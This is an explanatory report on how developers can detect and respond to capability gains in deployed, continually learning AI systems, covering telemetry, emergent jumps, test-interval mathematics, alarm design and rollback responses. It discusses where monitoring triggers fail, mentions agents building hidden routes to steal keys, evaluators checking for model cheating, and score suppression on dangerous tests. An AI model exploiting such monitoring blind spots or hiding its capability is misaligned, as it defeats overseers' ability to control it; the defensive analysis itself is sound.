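Telemetry gives early warning only if users' success rates on ordinary tasks rise before hazardous capability does, or along with it. This is most plausible where the ordinary and hazardous tasks require similar skills, as debugging and finding exploitable flaws do. Users also try a wide variety of tasks, so they may discover a new skill before evaluators think to test for it.

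Shared skills matter less where success is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update to its capability tests, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models are still improving quickly at tasks that a computer can check but are weaker at those that need judgement. For instance, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Coding telemetry is therefore probably a better guide to exploit development, where an attacker can see whether the exploit works, than to planning a biological attack.

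Automated AI research, for which some developers set capability thresholds, is a special case because it is their staff's ordinary work and the system doesn't refuse it. So success rates like OpenAI's measure this hazardous capability almost directly. Even so, METR found that much of the internal evidence it examined at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

In other fields, telemetry may lag well behind capability, because usage records can't show that an agent would succeed at a five-hour task if nobody asks it to do one. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile run in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first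 is human working time and the second is the agent's running time.

A user who runs 15 sessions a week takes almost a year to reach the 750 sessions at which full auto-approval is common, but an attacker has no reason to be that cautious. In the earlier example, growth of two tasks a week used up the safety margin in ten weeks.

Hazardous tasks themselves rarely appear in the records, because of refusals and because someone planning a serious crime may well avoid a service that keeps logs. A low success rate on the few that do appear is therefore very weak evidence that the system couldn't do them.

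### Privacy and rare tasks

Anthropic's researchers used a tool in which a model reads the transcripts and people see only grouped results. This let them report success by type of work and level of expertise without reading anyone's conversations, but they couldn't check the model's classifications against the transcripts by hand.

Anthropic can see less of what agents built on Claude by other companies do. It has no reliable way to link these agents' separate requests into sessions, so it can classify single actions but can't work out completion rates or retries. Among the 998,481 actions it examined, one of the riskiest groups consisted of attempts to build hidden routes for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes that many apparent thefts of data were security evaluations, so an increase in such testing could look like a rise in hazardous use.

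The tool also drops any group with too few customers. This protects people's privacy, but it removes the first successes that would be most useful as a warning. If 12 customers' agents began producing working exploits in the same week, a 50-user minimum like OpenAI's would hide all 12 cases. A developer could set a lower minimum for hazardous fields and let the count trigger a probe automatically, without anyone reading the conversations.

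Companies can examine their own staff's use of AI more closely. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring of the agents on its systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 of them to human reviewers. This monitoring screens for dangerous behaviour, but a similar system could screen for new skills.

### Testing the link

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether telemetry predicts results on hazardous capability tests. Events at OpenAI in 2026 are suggestive at best. Agents' success on research tasks generally rose from January to July, and on August 7 the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. That order is consistent with success rates being an early sign, but OpenAI attributes the restrictions that followed to the evidence about Astra and doesn't mention the success rates as a reason. The rates also cover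 agents in general, so we can't tell from them whether Astra improved at ordinary work before it improved at hacking.

Developers could use data they already have to check whether changes in the corrected success rate predicted changes in hazardous capability test scores. They would calculate the rate over the month before each past test. As with probes, they should compare copies of one agent that learned from different work. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would first have to start saving weekly totals for each type of task.

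## Whether sudden jumps defeat triggers built for gradual change

Most of the triggers described so far depend on a warning period, in which capability rises a little, the trigger fires, and the developer retests the system and adds safeguards before capability crosses the threshold. If capability rises all at once, there may be no such period.

### The margin condition

Suppose a trigger fires at the first check that shows a rise of at least $\delta$ since the last full test. At the check before that, the rise may have been just short of $\delta$, and capability may go on rising after the alarm. The safeguards will therefore be ready in time only if

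$$\delta + G_{\text{gap}} + G_{\text{wait}} < m$$

where $m$ is the safety margin, $G_{\text{gap}}$ is the growth between one check and the next, and $G_{\text{wait}}$ is the growth during the detection delay, the full test and the installation of safeguards.

In the earlier example, the margin was 20 tasks and the system gained two tasks a week. With weekly checks, $G_{\text{gap}}$ is two tasks. If the alarm comes without delay and is followed by three weeks of testing and three weeks of work on safeguards, $G_{\text{wait}}$ is 12 tasks. The trigger then has to fire at a rise of less than six tasks.

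When growth is steady, a developer can always meet the condition by checking more often, lowering $\delta$ or preparing safeguards in advance. But if capability jumps by 25 tasks at once, $G_{\text{gap}}$ is at least 25 however short the interval, so the condition fails even if $\delta$ is zero. A trigger that fires only after capability rises cannot prevent that crossing.

A trigger built for gradual change can still limit how long a sudden crossing goes unnoticed, because large rises are the easiest to detect, as the CUSUM example showed. If the developer responds to an alarm by immediately restoring the last fully tested weights and memory store, users have the more capable system for a few days instead of several weeks. But every false alarm would then interrupt the service.

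### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers disagree about how often capabilities really jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

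Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters. A developer could likewise attribute a low score on a hazardous capability test to a model's design when a larger model with a similar design would score higher.

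In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model completes each with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the whole attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is $p^n$. For a ten-step task:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
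|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The first ten-point gain in the table adds about two points to the task score, and the gain from 80% to 90% adds 24. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. None of the four GPT-3 models available to them was between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters,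 a 26-fold gap across which steady growth can look like a jump.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions using the probability that models gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still rose sharply only after the models' general prediction error had fallen below a certain point. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes cases where training runs that differ only in their random seeds split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs then rises gradually even though individual runs jump.

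An average could also hide sudden jumps in a few separately learning copies of one agent. If ten copies in 1,000 jump from completing 30 tasks to completing 90, and the rest don't change, the average rises by only 0.6 tasks. A developer that monitors the average would see almost no change, although ten customers have an agent far above the threshold.

The dispute matters less for reassessment triggers than it might seem. An attacker usually needs every step to work, so success on the whole task is the right measure of the hazard, even if it is a harsh one. But Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a good reason to base the trigger on single steps. As success per step climbs from 60% to 80%, the task score rises only from about 1% to 11%, so improvement shows up much earlier in the step score. If every task in the 100-task cyber test had ten equally hard steps, a rise in step success from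 88.7% to 93.3% would cover the whole margin between 30 and 50 tasks.

Real steps differ in difficulty, so the task score can still jump suddenly. An agent that always completes nine steps of a ten-step task but never the tenth has an average step score of 90% and a task score of zero. Once it learns the tenth step, both scores rise to 100%.

### Sudden learning during training

The evidence on emergence mostly compares models of different sizes, whereas a deployed system changes over time. The best-known example of a single network improving suddenly is grokking. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums in clock arithmetic, such as 8 + 7 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. The network soon gets the training sums right but fails on the others. Much later, sometimes after thousands more passes through the same data, it quickly learns to get almost all the others right.

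*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the visible jump in test score as "a delayed readout of a slow internal change". The network first memorises the answers, then gradually builds a general method that takes over once it is good enough. In clock arithmetic, researchers can measure parts of that method growing before the test score moves. Such a measurement would make an excellent trigger, but researchers only know which parts to measure because they have worked out how the finished network does the sums. Nobody has a comparable description of how a large model writes an exploit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that changes inside a model and changes in its behaviour need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt.

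Evidence from language models' initial training is less dramatic. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studied small models with up to 130 million parameters. The models learned to judge grammar correctly first in examples whose key phrase had appeared in their training data, and only later in other examples. The later improvement was delayed but not necessarily sudden. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that grokking also occurs in large-scale training, but at different times for different abilities, so an average across abilities could hide the jumps.

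The experiment most relevant to deployed systems used reinforcement learning, the method behind Cursor's Composer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with four billion parameters on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a game about building robot-sorting factories. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles so that the model could not have seen any solutions. Before this training, the model solved none of the puzzles of the chosen type, even with 128 attempts at each.

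Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it never produced any. Rewarding partial solutions helped for about 100 training steps, then progress stalled. Sun and colleagues therefore rewarded partial solutions first, then switched to rewarding complete ones. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

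Each step involved 768 attempts, so the flat period covered roughly 350,000. A daily probe of 50 puzzles would probably have shown zero on most days. A probe that gave partial credit would have shown some early progress but no sign of when the jump would come.

The new skill carried over to harder versions of familiar problems and to some new combinations of skills, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of solution. A jump in ordinary programming skill might therefore improve a closely related hazardous skill without affecting less related ones.

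### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when an ability would appear, using only models that didn't yet have it. They relied on the fact that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at an earlier stage of general training, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear earlier still. Their method has four steps:

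1. Save copies of a model at several stages of its initial training, when it still does no better than guessing on the task.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount, find the stage at which performance starts to rise.
4. Extrapolate to the few examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt.

They measured the stage of training by the model's prediction error on general text, $\ell$, which falls as training continues. With $D$ fine-tuning examples, they modelled performance as

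$$\text{Perf} = A\max\big(E(D) - \ell,\, 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Performance stays at a floor of $B$ until $\ell$ falls below $E(D)$, the point of emergence, and then rises. The other constants come from fitting the curve to the data.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve on models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. They predicted the point of emergence accurately on all four benchmarks, but how far ahead they could predict it varied. On the MMLU knowledge test, they could make the prediction from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 for common sense and 2.3 for grammar.

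If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a factor of 4.3 gives about eight months' notice and a factor of 1.9 gives about three and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, both periods would halve. OpenAI had predicted some results across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but only for abilities that smaller models had already begun to show.

This method needs adapting for deployed systems, which don't move along a curve of falling prediction error. At each full test, a developer could instead record how many demonstrations a copy of the system needs before it starts to succeed at a hazardous task. If it needed 2,000 in March, 500 in June and 100 in September, the system would seem to be getting close to the ability, even if it still scored zero without demonstrations. Nobody seems to have tested this on a system that learns in use. Snell and colleagues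 also expect fine-tuning on one task to work less well for agents that have to combine many skills.

### Jumps that a developer can date

In deployed systems, jumps can have several causes, and the developer knows when some of them will happen.

| Cause of the jump | Does the developer know the date? | What a test beforehand can measure |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, permission or base model | Yes | The whole jump, if evaluators test the new configuration |
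| Imported skill | Yes, unless users can import skills freely | Most of the jump, if the agent can't use the skill until after a check |
| Method that the agent discovers and saves | No | Very little |
| Old skill unlocked by a little training | No | Most of the jump, if evaluators fine-tuned a copy |
| New skill learned through long training | No | Perhaps how close it is |
| Better prompting technique found by users | No | Only what evaluators' own techniques can achieve |

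A developer needs no warning period for a capability jump with a known date, because it can produce the jump in the laboratory first. For example, the five-point rise in Epoch's index in November 2026 came with a new model that Anthropic could test before release.

A method that an agent discovers by itself, like the puzzle-solving program that GPT-4o saved in the Dynamic Cheatsheet experiment, is harder to plan for. But the developer controls when a saved method takes effect. If the memory system holds back new scripts until a quick check has run, any jump happens during the check, before users have access to the scripts. A company can also run a probe on every new version of the weights before releasing it.

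Holding back changes until they are checked works only if the check tests the new skill, and it makes the agent slower to benefit from its experience. It also can't prevent jumps within a single session, or jumps caused by a prompting technique that users discover.

### Whether test dates should depend on noticing a jump

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. To score well on test frequency, a company had to retest both at fixed times and after set increases in training compute, and to justify the intervals. Six of the 12 companies scored zero on test frequency.

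Google DeepMind scored 10%. Stelling and colleagues objected that its rule for reassessing later versions of a model depends on noticing jumps in capability, and "jumps may be larger than mitigations can prepare for" by the time anyone notices them. They recommended testing frequently and at regular intervals instead. They also noted that Google refers to a "safety buffer" without saying how large it is, so outsiders can't check whether it meets anything like the margin condition.

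The objection holds when triggers are the only reason to retest, because a jump they miss never leads to a full test. But a fixed schedule doesn't prevent a 25-task jump from exceeding a 20-task margin. If the jump came the day after a half-yearly test, it could go unnoticed for 29 weeks, while a good detector might find it within days. If a detector would find a jump too late for mitigations to be ready, the next scheduled test would too. So the objection supports using a schedule as a backstop, but it doesn't show that developers should stop looking for jumps between scheduled tests.

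Stelling and colleagues make two other recommendations that deal with jumps more directly. They want companies to specify safeguards in advance, which could cut several weeks from $G_{\text{wait}}$, and to base the safety margin on forecasts of later improvements, using the speed of past ones. A developer could find the largest gain that any tool, skill or update has produced on its cyber test and make the margin at least that big. The next jump could still be larger, but this is better than a margin with no justification.

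Anthropic's policy scored 100% on test frequency because its former rule was based on both time and effective compute. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks undisclosed changes to such policies, when Anthropic announced the Risk Reports, it gave their schedule but did not mention dropping the compute trigger.

### Forecasting from simulated histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose predicting how a learning system will change. Evaluators would run copies of the system in sandboxes, or controlled environments, for many sessions each. Some copies would follow scripts, some would work with simulated users, and some would choose their own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and test each copy.

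Each run would produce examples that combine the system's state, its next experiences and its later test results. Evaluators could use these to train a monitor that predicts, for instance, whether an agent with a certain memory store will cross a capability threshold after another month of security work. The monitor should also report its uncertainty and flag agents that are becoming harder to predict. In an early example, which covers only learning within one session, a statistical model predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context.

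Pacchiardi and colleagues name two possible obstacles. The first is sensitivity to small differences, as in weather forecasting. If an initial error $e_0$ grows exponentially at rate $\lambda$, a forecast stays within a tolerance $e_{\max}$ only for a time

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{e_{\max}}{e_0}$$

Suppose errors double every week and the developer can tolerate an error of ten tasks. A forecast that starts with an error of 0.1 tasks is useful for about six and a half weeks. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely adds only about three more weeks.

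The second obstacle is that a system may have several stable outcomes, or attractors. An agent that happens to save a few notes on software flaws may retrieve them more often, take on more security work as a result, and save more such notes. Another copy might start doing spreadsheet work and stay with it. If one history in 1,000 leads to a dangerous outcome, 200 sandbox runs have an 82% chance of missing it, but about ten of 10,000 deployed copies would reach it. An attacker who steers an agent towards that outcome makes it far more likely.

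One pair of diverging runs can show that a system is sensitive, but no number of well-behaved runs can rule out sensitivity or undiscovered attractors. Nobody knows how serious either problem is for today's agents, and Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting sandbox experiments now to find out.

They also suggest designing systems that are easier to predict, for example by choosing learning rules that make copies with slightly different states grow more alike over time. Developers could limit how much experience a system accumulates to the range in which forecasts are reliable. They could also install circuit-breakers, which pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the system will change. Unlike an ordinary trigger, a circuit-breaker could act before any capability has risen, so it might stop some jumps that, according to the margin condition, a trigger can't.

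### Testing for later jumps in advance

A developer can also simulate some likely jumps during the full test. Suppose the system solves 30 of the 100 cyber tasks in its ordinary configuration, and the threshold is 50. Evaluators then fine-tune a copy on similar tasks, install the best expert-written skills, raise the token limit and allow several attempts. With these changes, the copy solves 44 tasks.

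If the deployed system later unlocks the same skills or finds the same methods, its score may jump by 14 tasks but will still be below the threshold. The developer should therefore treat 44 as the measured capability and the remaining six tasks as the margin for anything the evaluators didn't anticipate. The main drawback of this approach is that the developer may need the stronger safeguards for a level the ordinary system might never reach. If the strengthened copy had solved 55 tasks, for example, the developer would need them immediately.

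It covers unlocked skills much better than newly learned ones. Snell and colleagues don't know whether their fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or just brings out an existing ability.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, evaluators would have found no ability in the original model, even with 128 attempts at each puzzle, or in a copy trained with rewards only for complete solutions. The skill appeared only with a particular sequence of rewards and after hundreds of steps with no apparent progress. Before letting a system learn from live use, a developer should therefore run the same training method on an isolated copy, with hazardous exercises included, for at least as many steps as it plans to allow before the next full test.

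## How sensitive a trigger should be

A developer has to decide how much evidence justifies another full test. A very sensitive trigger leads to many tests that find nothing, while an insensitive one leaves a threshold crossing unnoticed for longer. Engineers have the same problem with hidden faults, such as a backup pump that stopped working months ago. Reliability theory offers a way to weigh the effort of inspection against the harm of leaving a fault undetected.

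### What a full test costs

Computing is often the cheapest part of a retest. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, one attempt at a cyber task with a limit of 50 million tokens costs about \$10 on average and always less than \$60. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would therefore cost about \$10,000. A lower token limit would save money but could hide real ability, since models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Costs also depend on the agent's configuration, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks.

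Calendar time is harder to reduce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs that should take a day in theory but takes at least one to two weeks in practice, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated. Outside evaluators often get one to three weeks, which is enough to find only obvious problems, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

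Trials with human participants cost far more. METR (2026) puts the cost of one trial, run by the research group Active Site, at \$1.9 million. In that trial, 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks for eight weeks, some with AI and some with only the internet. It took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out during the trial itself.

A figure of \$100,000 therefore seems reasonable for a test that combines automated tasks with a few weeks of specialists' time. A trial like Active Site's costs 19 times as much.

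### The best interval between tests

Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, start from the best-known model of the problem, which Richard Barlow, Frank Proschan and a colleague developed for systems whose failure only an inspection can reveal. Here the "failure" is a threshold crossing. Let $c$ be the cost of a test, $r$ the expected number of crossings a year, and $k$ the loss for each year that a crossing goes unnoticed. (Earlier sections used $r$ for the growth rate of capability.)

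With tests $T$ years apart, the developer spends $c/T$ a year on testing. A crossing goes unnoticed for $T/2$ on average, leaving aside the length of the test, so the total yearly cost is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{rkT}{2}$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when a slight change in $T$ makes no difference, which means that $c/T^2 = rk/2$. Solving for $T$ gives

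$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rk}}$$

Suppose a test costs \$100,000, the developer expects one crossing every five years, and a crossing costs \$50 million for each year it goes unnoticed. The best interval between tests is then about 52 days. The developer would spend about \$700,000 a year on tests and expect to lose the same amount to unnoticed crossings.

A longer test doesn't change the best interval, but it increases the loss. A three-week test adds nearly \$580,000 a year in this example, because every crossing goes unnoticed for three more weeks. Finishing each test a week sooner would save about \$190,000 a year, so it would be worth the developer paying up to \$27,000 more per test.

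All three inputs are guesses, so it matters how much the answer changes when one of them is wrong by a factor of ten:

| Input and estimate | Best interval if the true value is a tenth of the estimate | Best interval if it is ten times the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a test: \$100,000 | 16 days | 163 days |
| Crossings a year: 0.2 | 163 days | 16 days |
| Yearly loss from an unnoticed crossing: \$50 million | 163 days | 16 days |

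Because of the square root, a tenfold error in one input changes the interval only about threefold. A developer that kept to 52 days with such an error would have a total cost 74% higher than with the best interval, compared with only 6% higher with a twofold error. But if the crossing rate and the loss are both ten times higher than the developer thinks, its interval is ten times too long and its total cost is five times the minimum. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a minimax schedule, which limits the worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

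For a \$1.9 million trial, the same formula gives an interval of about seven and a half months. METR proposes a similar schedule, with human trials about twice a year and cheaper benchmarks for each model in between.

The crossing rate usually isn't constant, because it rises as the safety margin shrinks. The best interval between tests is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate, so if new evidence suggests that the rate has risen ninefold, from 0.2 to 1.8 a year, the interval should fall from 52 days to 17. In Kaio and Osaki's numerical example, where failure becomes more likely with age, the best gap falls from 123 time units before the first inspection to 65 before the fifth. Three simpler ways of choosing the dates each cost less than 0.5% more than the best schedule in their example.

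The formula assumes that a test always detects a crossing. If each test independently has a one-in-three chance of missing a crossing, Kaio and Osaki's version for imperfect inspections shortens the 52 days to 37.

Tests are also most likely to miss a crossing when it has only just happened. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests ordered by the severity of the danger each can detect. If the threshold is $y^*$ and the real capability is $y$, the chance of noticing the crossing is

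$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} s(u)\,du\right)$$

where $s(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$. With a sensitivity of 0.2 per task, that chance is 18% when the system is one task above the threshold, 63% at five tasks above and 86% at ten. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend building some tests close to the current estimate of capability and others for much more severe dangers.

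### When an alarm justifies a test

A trigger gives the developer a reason to test before the next scheduled date. Let $q$ be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that the system has crossed the threshold, and let $\tau$ be the time until the next scheduled test. If a crossing has happened, testing now instead of waiting avoids a loss of about $k\tau$. The developer should therefore test now if

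$$q\,k\tau > c$$

A trigger should be more sensitive when the next scheduled test is further away. With the same costs as before, a test is worthwhile at a probability above 0.4% if the next scheduled test is six months away, above 2.8% if it is 26 days away, and above 10% if it is a week away.

Civil engineers use both kinds of rule for structures that deteriorate. *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (2020) describes inspections at equal intervals and inspections timed for just before the yearly probability of failure reaches a set limit. The second rule needs a good model of how cracks grow. No such model exists for an agent's capabilities, so a developer has to estimate $q$ from how often its triggers have been right.

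### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the system is now closer to its threshold and has a 1% chance of crossing it in any week. A weekly trigger catches 80% of crossings and has a false alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 such weeks, there would be 100 crossings, and the trigger would catch 80. It would also fire in 495 of the 9,900 weeks without a crossing. About 14% of the 575 alarms would be real, and alarms would come about three times a year.

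A trigger that is wrong six times out of seven can still be useful, because each alarm raises the probability of a crossing from 1% to 14%. By the rule above, that justifies a \$100,000 test if the next scheduled one is more than about five days away, but a \$1.9 million trial only if the next one is more than 100 days away.

The same trigger is much less useful on a system far from its threshold. If the weekly chance of crossing it is 0.1%, only 1.6% of alarms are real, and a \$100,000 test makes sense only if the next scheduled one is at least 46 days away. A developer could therefore make the trigger less sensitive after a full test finds a wide margin, and more sensitive as the margin shrinks.

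SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that wrongly ruling out a biological danger is far worse than a false alarm. That supports accepting many false alarms, but only up to a limit, because every unnecessary test occupies specialists who could be testing something else. The false alarm rate will also change as the system learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor calibrated at release may start to flag inputs that the system has since learned to handle correctly.

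### Combining several triggers

A developer will probably run several triggers, and retesting whenever any of them fires increases the number of false alarms. If five independent triggers each have a 5% weekly false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%, which works out to roughly one a month.

Requiring at least two triggers to fire in the same week removes most false alarms. If each of the five triggers catches half of all crossings, this rule catches 81% of them, with a false alarm rate of 2.3%. Both figures are better than those for the single trigger in the earlier example.

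A weighted score does the same for triggers of unequal quality. If trigger $i$ catches a share $a_i$ of crossings and has a false alarm rate $f_i$, the odds of a crossing change by a factor of

$$\frac{a_i}{f_i} \text{ if it fires}, \qquad \frac{1-a_i}{1-f_i} \text{ if it stays silent}$$

When a good probe that catches 70% of crossings with 2% false alarms fires, it multiplies the odds that a crossing has occurred by 35. A count of memory entries that catches 30% with 20% false alarms multiplies them by only 1.5, so it would take almost nine independent alarms of that quality to match one from the probe.

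A trigger that stays silent is also evidence, against a crossing. With the five equal triggers and a 1% starting probability, one alarm and four silent triggers lower the chance of a crossing slightly, to 0.8%. Two alarms raise it to 13%, and three raise it to 74%.

In a two-stage design, any single alarm leads to a quick check, and only a positive check leads to a full test. The quick check might use 50 tasks, each run three times on the current system and three times on the last fully tested version. At AISI's average price, those 300 runs would cost \$3,000. Suppose the check confirms 90% of real crossings and 10% of false alarms.

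The table compares these designs for a system with a 1% weekly chance of crossing. Every design also includes a full test every six months, so a crossing that the triggers miss goes undetected for 13 weeks on average and costs \$12.5 million.

| Rule for a full test | Crossings caught by the rule | Extra full tests a year | Share that find a crossing | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger (80% caught, 5% false alarms) | 80% | 3.0 | 14% | \$1.8 million |
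| Any one of five weaker triggers | 97% | 12.1 | 4% | \$1.6 million |
| At least two of the five | 81% | 1.6 | 27% | \$1.6 million |
| Any one of the five, then a quick check | 87% | 1.6 | 28% | \$1.2 million |

The two-stage design costs the least here because it starts with very sensitive triggers and then discards most of the false alarms cheaply. Testing after any alarm does surprisingly well, since even 12 tests a year cost little compared with an unnoticed crossing. But if each trial cost \$1.9 million, the same rule would cost more than \$20 million a year.

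Real triggers are not independent. A large new customer could speed up memory growth, set off a drift detector and raise the deployment success rate in the same week, without any gain in hazardous capability. Counting these as three independent pieces of evidence would greatly overstate the probability that the system has crossed a capability threshold. A developer can treat triggers that tend to fire together as one, or use its records to estimate how often each combination occurs without a gain in hazardous capability.

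Several published procedures work in stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how large developers test their models. They may begin by comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for specific skills that experts consider bottlenecks, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Finally, they may simulate much of an attack, with and without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes forecasting the results of human trials from benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast passes a set level.

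Spot checks or a calendar are needed in any design, because triggers miss some crossings. If the triggers catch a share $a$ of crossings, the scheduled tests only have to find the rest, and the best interval becomes

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rk(1-a)}}$$

At a 1% weekly chance of crossing, a developer without triggers should test every 32 days, at a total cost of \$2.3 million a year. With the two-stage design, the best interval is 89 days. Even triggers that catch three quarters of all crossings only double the interval.

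### Between the alarm and the result

The system usually stays in use while evaluators test a copy. If the alarm has a 14% chance of being real, waiting three weeks has an expected cost of about \$400,000, four times the cost of the test. The developer's decisions during those weeks can therefore matter more than any savings on testing.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to restrict a model after release, from blocking individual users to shutting it down. The table applies several of them to a system that keeps learning and adds two that only such a system needs.

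| Response | What it prevents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pause learning | Further gains during the test | The system keeps any dangerous skill it already has |
| Restore the last fully tested weights and memory store | Use of anything learned since then | Customers lose useful learning too |
| Remove code execution, internet access or fine-tuning | Attacks that depend on these features | Ordinary work that needs them stops |
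| Cap tokens, requests or session length | Long or repeated attempts | Heavy users lose service, and attackers can open more accounts |
| Limit access to approved customers | Use by strangers | Attackers may steal an approved account |
| Shut the system down | All use | Other companies' products may fail |

Pausing learning does little harm, so developers can make it automatic after the first alarm. If the agent had been gaining two tasks a week, a three-week pause would prevent it from gaining six more. The pause would also keep the deployed system the same as the copy under test, so the test result would still apply when it arrived.

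Restoring the old version needs stronger evidence. Suppose this would prevent 90% of the expected loss during a three-week test but cost customers \$1 million in lost work. Restoring it would then be worthwhile if the probability of a crossing were above about 39%. The 14% probability after a single alarm would be too low, but a quick check that confirmed the alarm might raise it enough. If the developer restricted the system after every alarm, three alarms a year would mean nine weeks of restricted service.

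The developer should keep a copy of the newer version for the evaluators. It should also restore the whole memory store instead of deleting only suspicious entries, because an agent may have copied the contents of those entries into other notes. Some customers may need an exception. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, safety-critical users keep the current model while everyone else gets the previous generation. They recommend agreeing on such fallbacks in contracts beforehand.

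They also suggest deciding in advance which responses are automatic and who can order the rest. In Toyota's factories, any worker could pull a cord to stop the production line. A developer could similarly let anyone on the evaluation team pause the system's learning, but allow only senior executives to order a shutdown.

These responses work only while the developer controls the system. METR similarly says that a few months at higher risk while waiting for the results of human trials may be tolerable if the developer can still tighten the safeguards, but not if it has released the weights. The safeguards also have to be ready when they are needed, and METR estimates that recent filters for questions about biological and similar weapons took teams of engineers months to build.

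### Prices, incentives and ignored alarms

The \$50 million a year is the least certain number in these calculations. Nobody can put a credible price on a slightly higher chance of a pandemic, and the loss may not grow steadily with time, since a single attack could do all the damage in the first week. The loss also depends on which other models are available. When Google judges whether a risk is acceptable, it considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

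A developer can get around this by using the formula backwards to find the cost its test schedule implies. If it runs a \$100,000 test every six months and expects 0.2 crossings a year, it is acting as if an unnoticed crossing cost \$4 million a year. A board of directors may find it easier to say whether that figure is far too low than to name the right one. The margin condition still applies whatever figure the board chooses, because the schedule with the lowest expected cost can still leave too little time to install safeguards.

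A developer also has reasons to set its triggers loosely. It pays for every test, but most of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on other people. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, its own best interval between tests rises from 52 days to 163. If it expects to bear a hundredth, the interval rises to about 17 months. Competition is another reason, because a developer that restricts its system may lose customers to a rival. Bova and colleagues identify competition between developers as one of two main reasons why testing could fail to give adequate warning. SecureBio adds that a company could suppress a model's score on a dangerous test while its real capability kept growing. An outside body could counter some of these incentives by setting the assumed loss and the minimum sensitivity, and by checking the alarm records.

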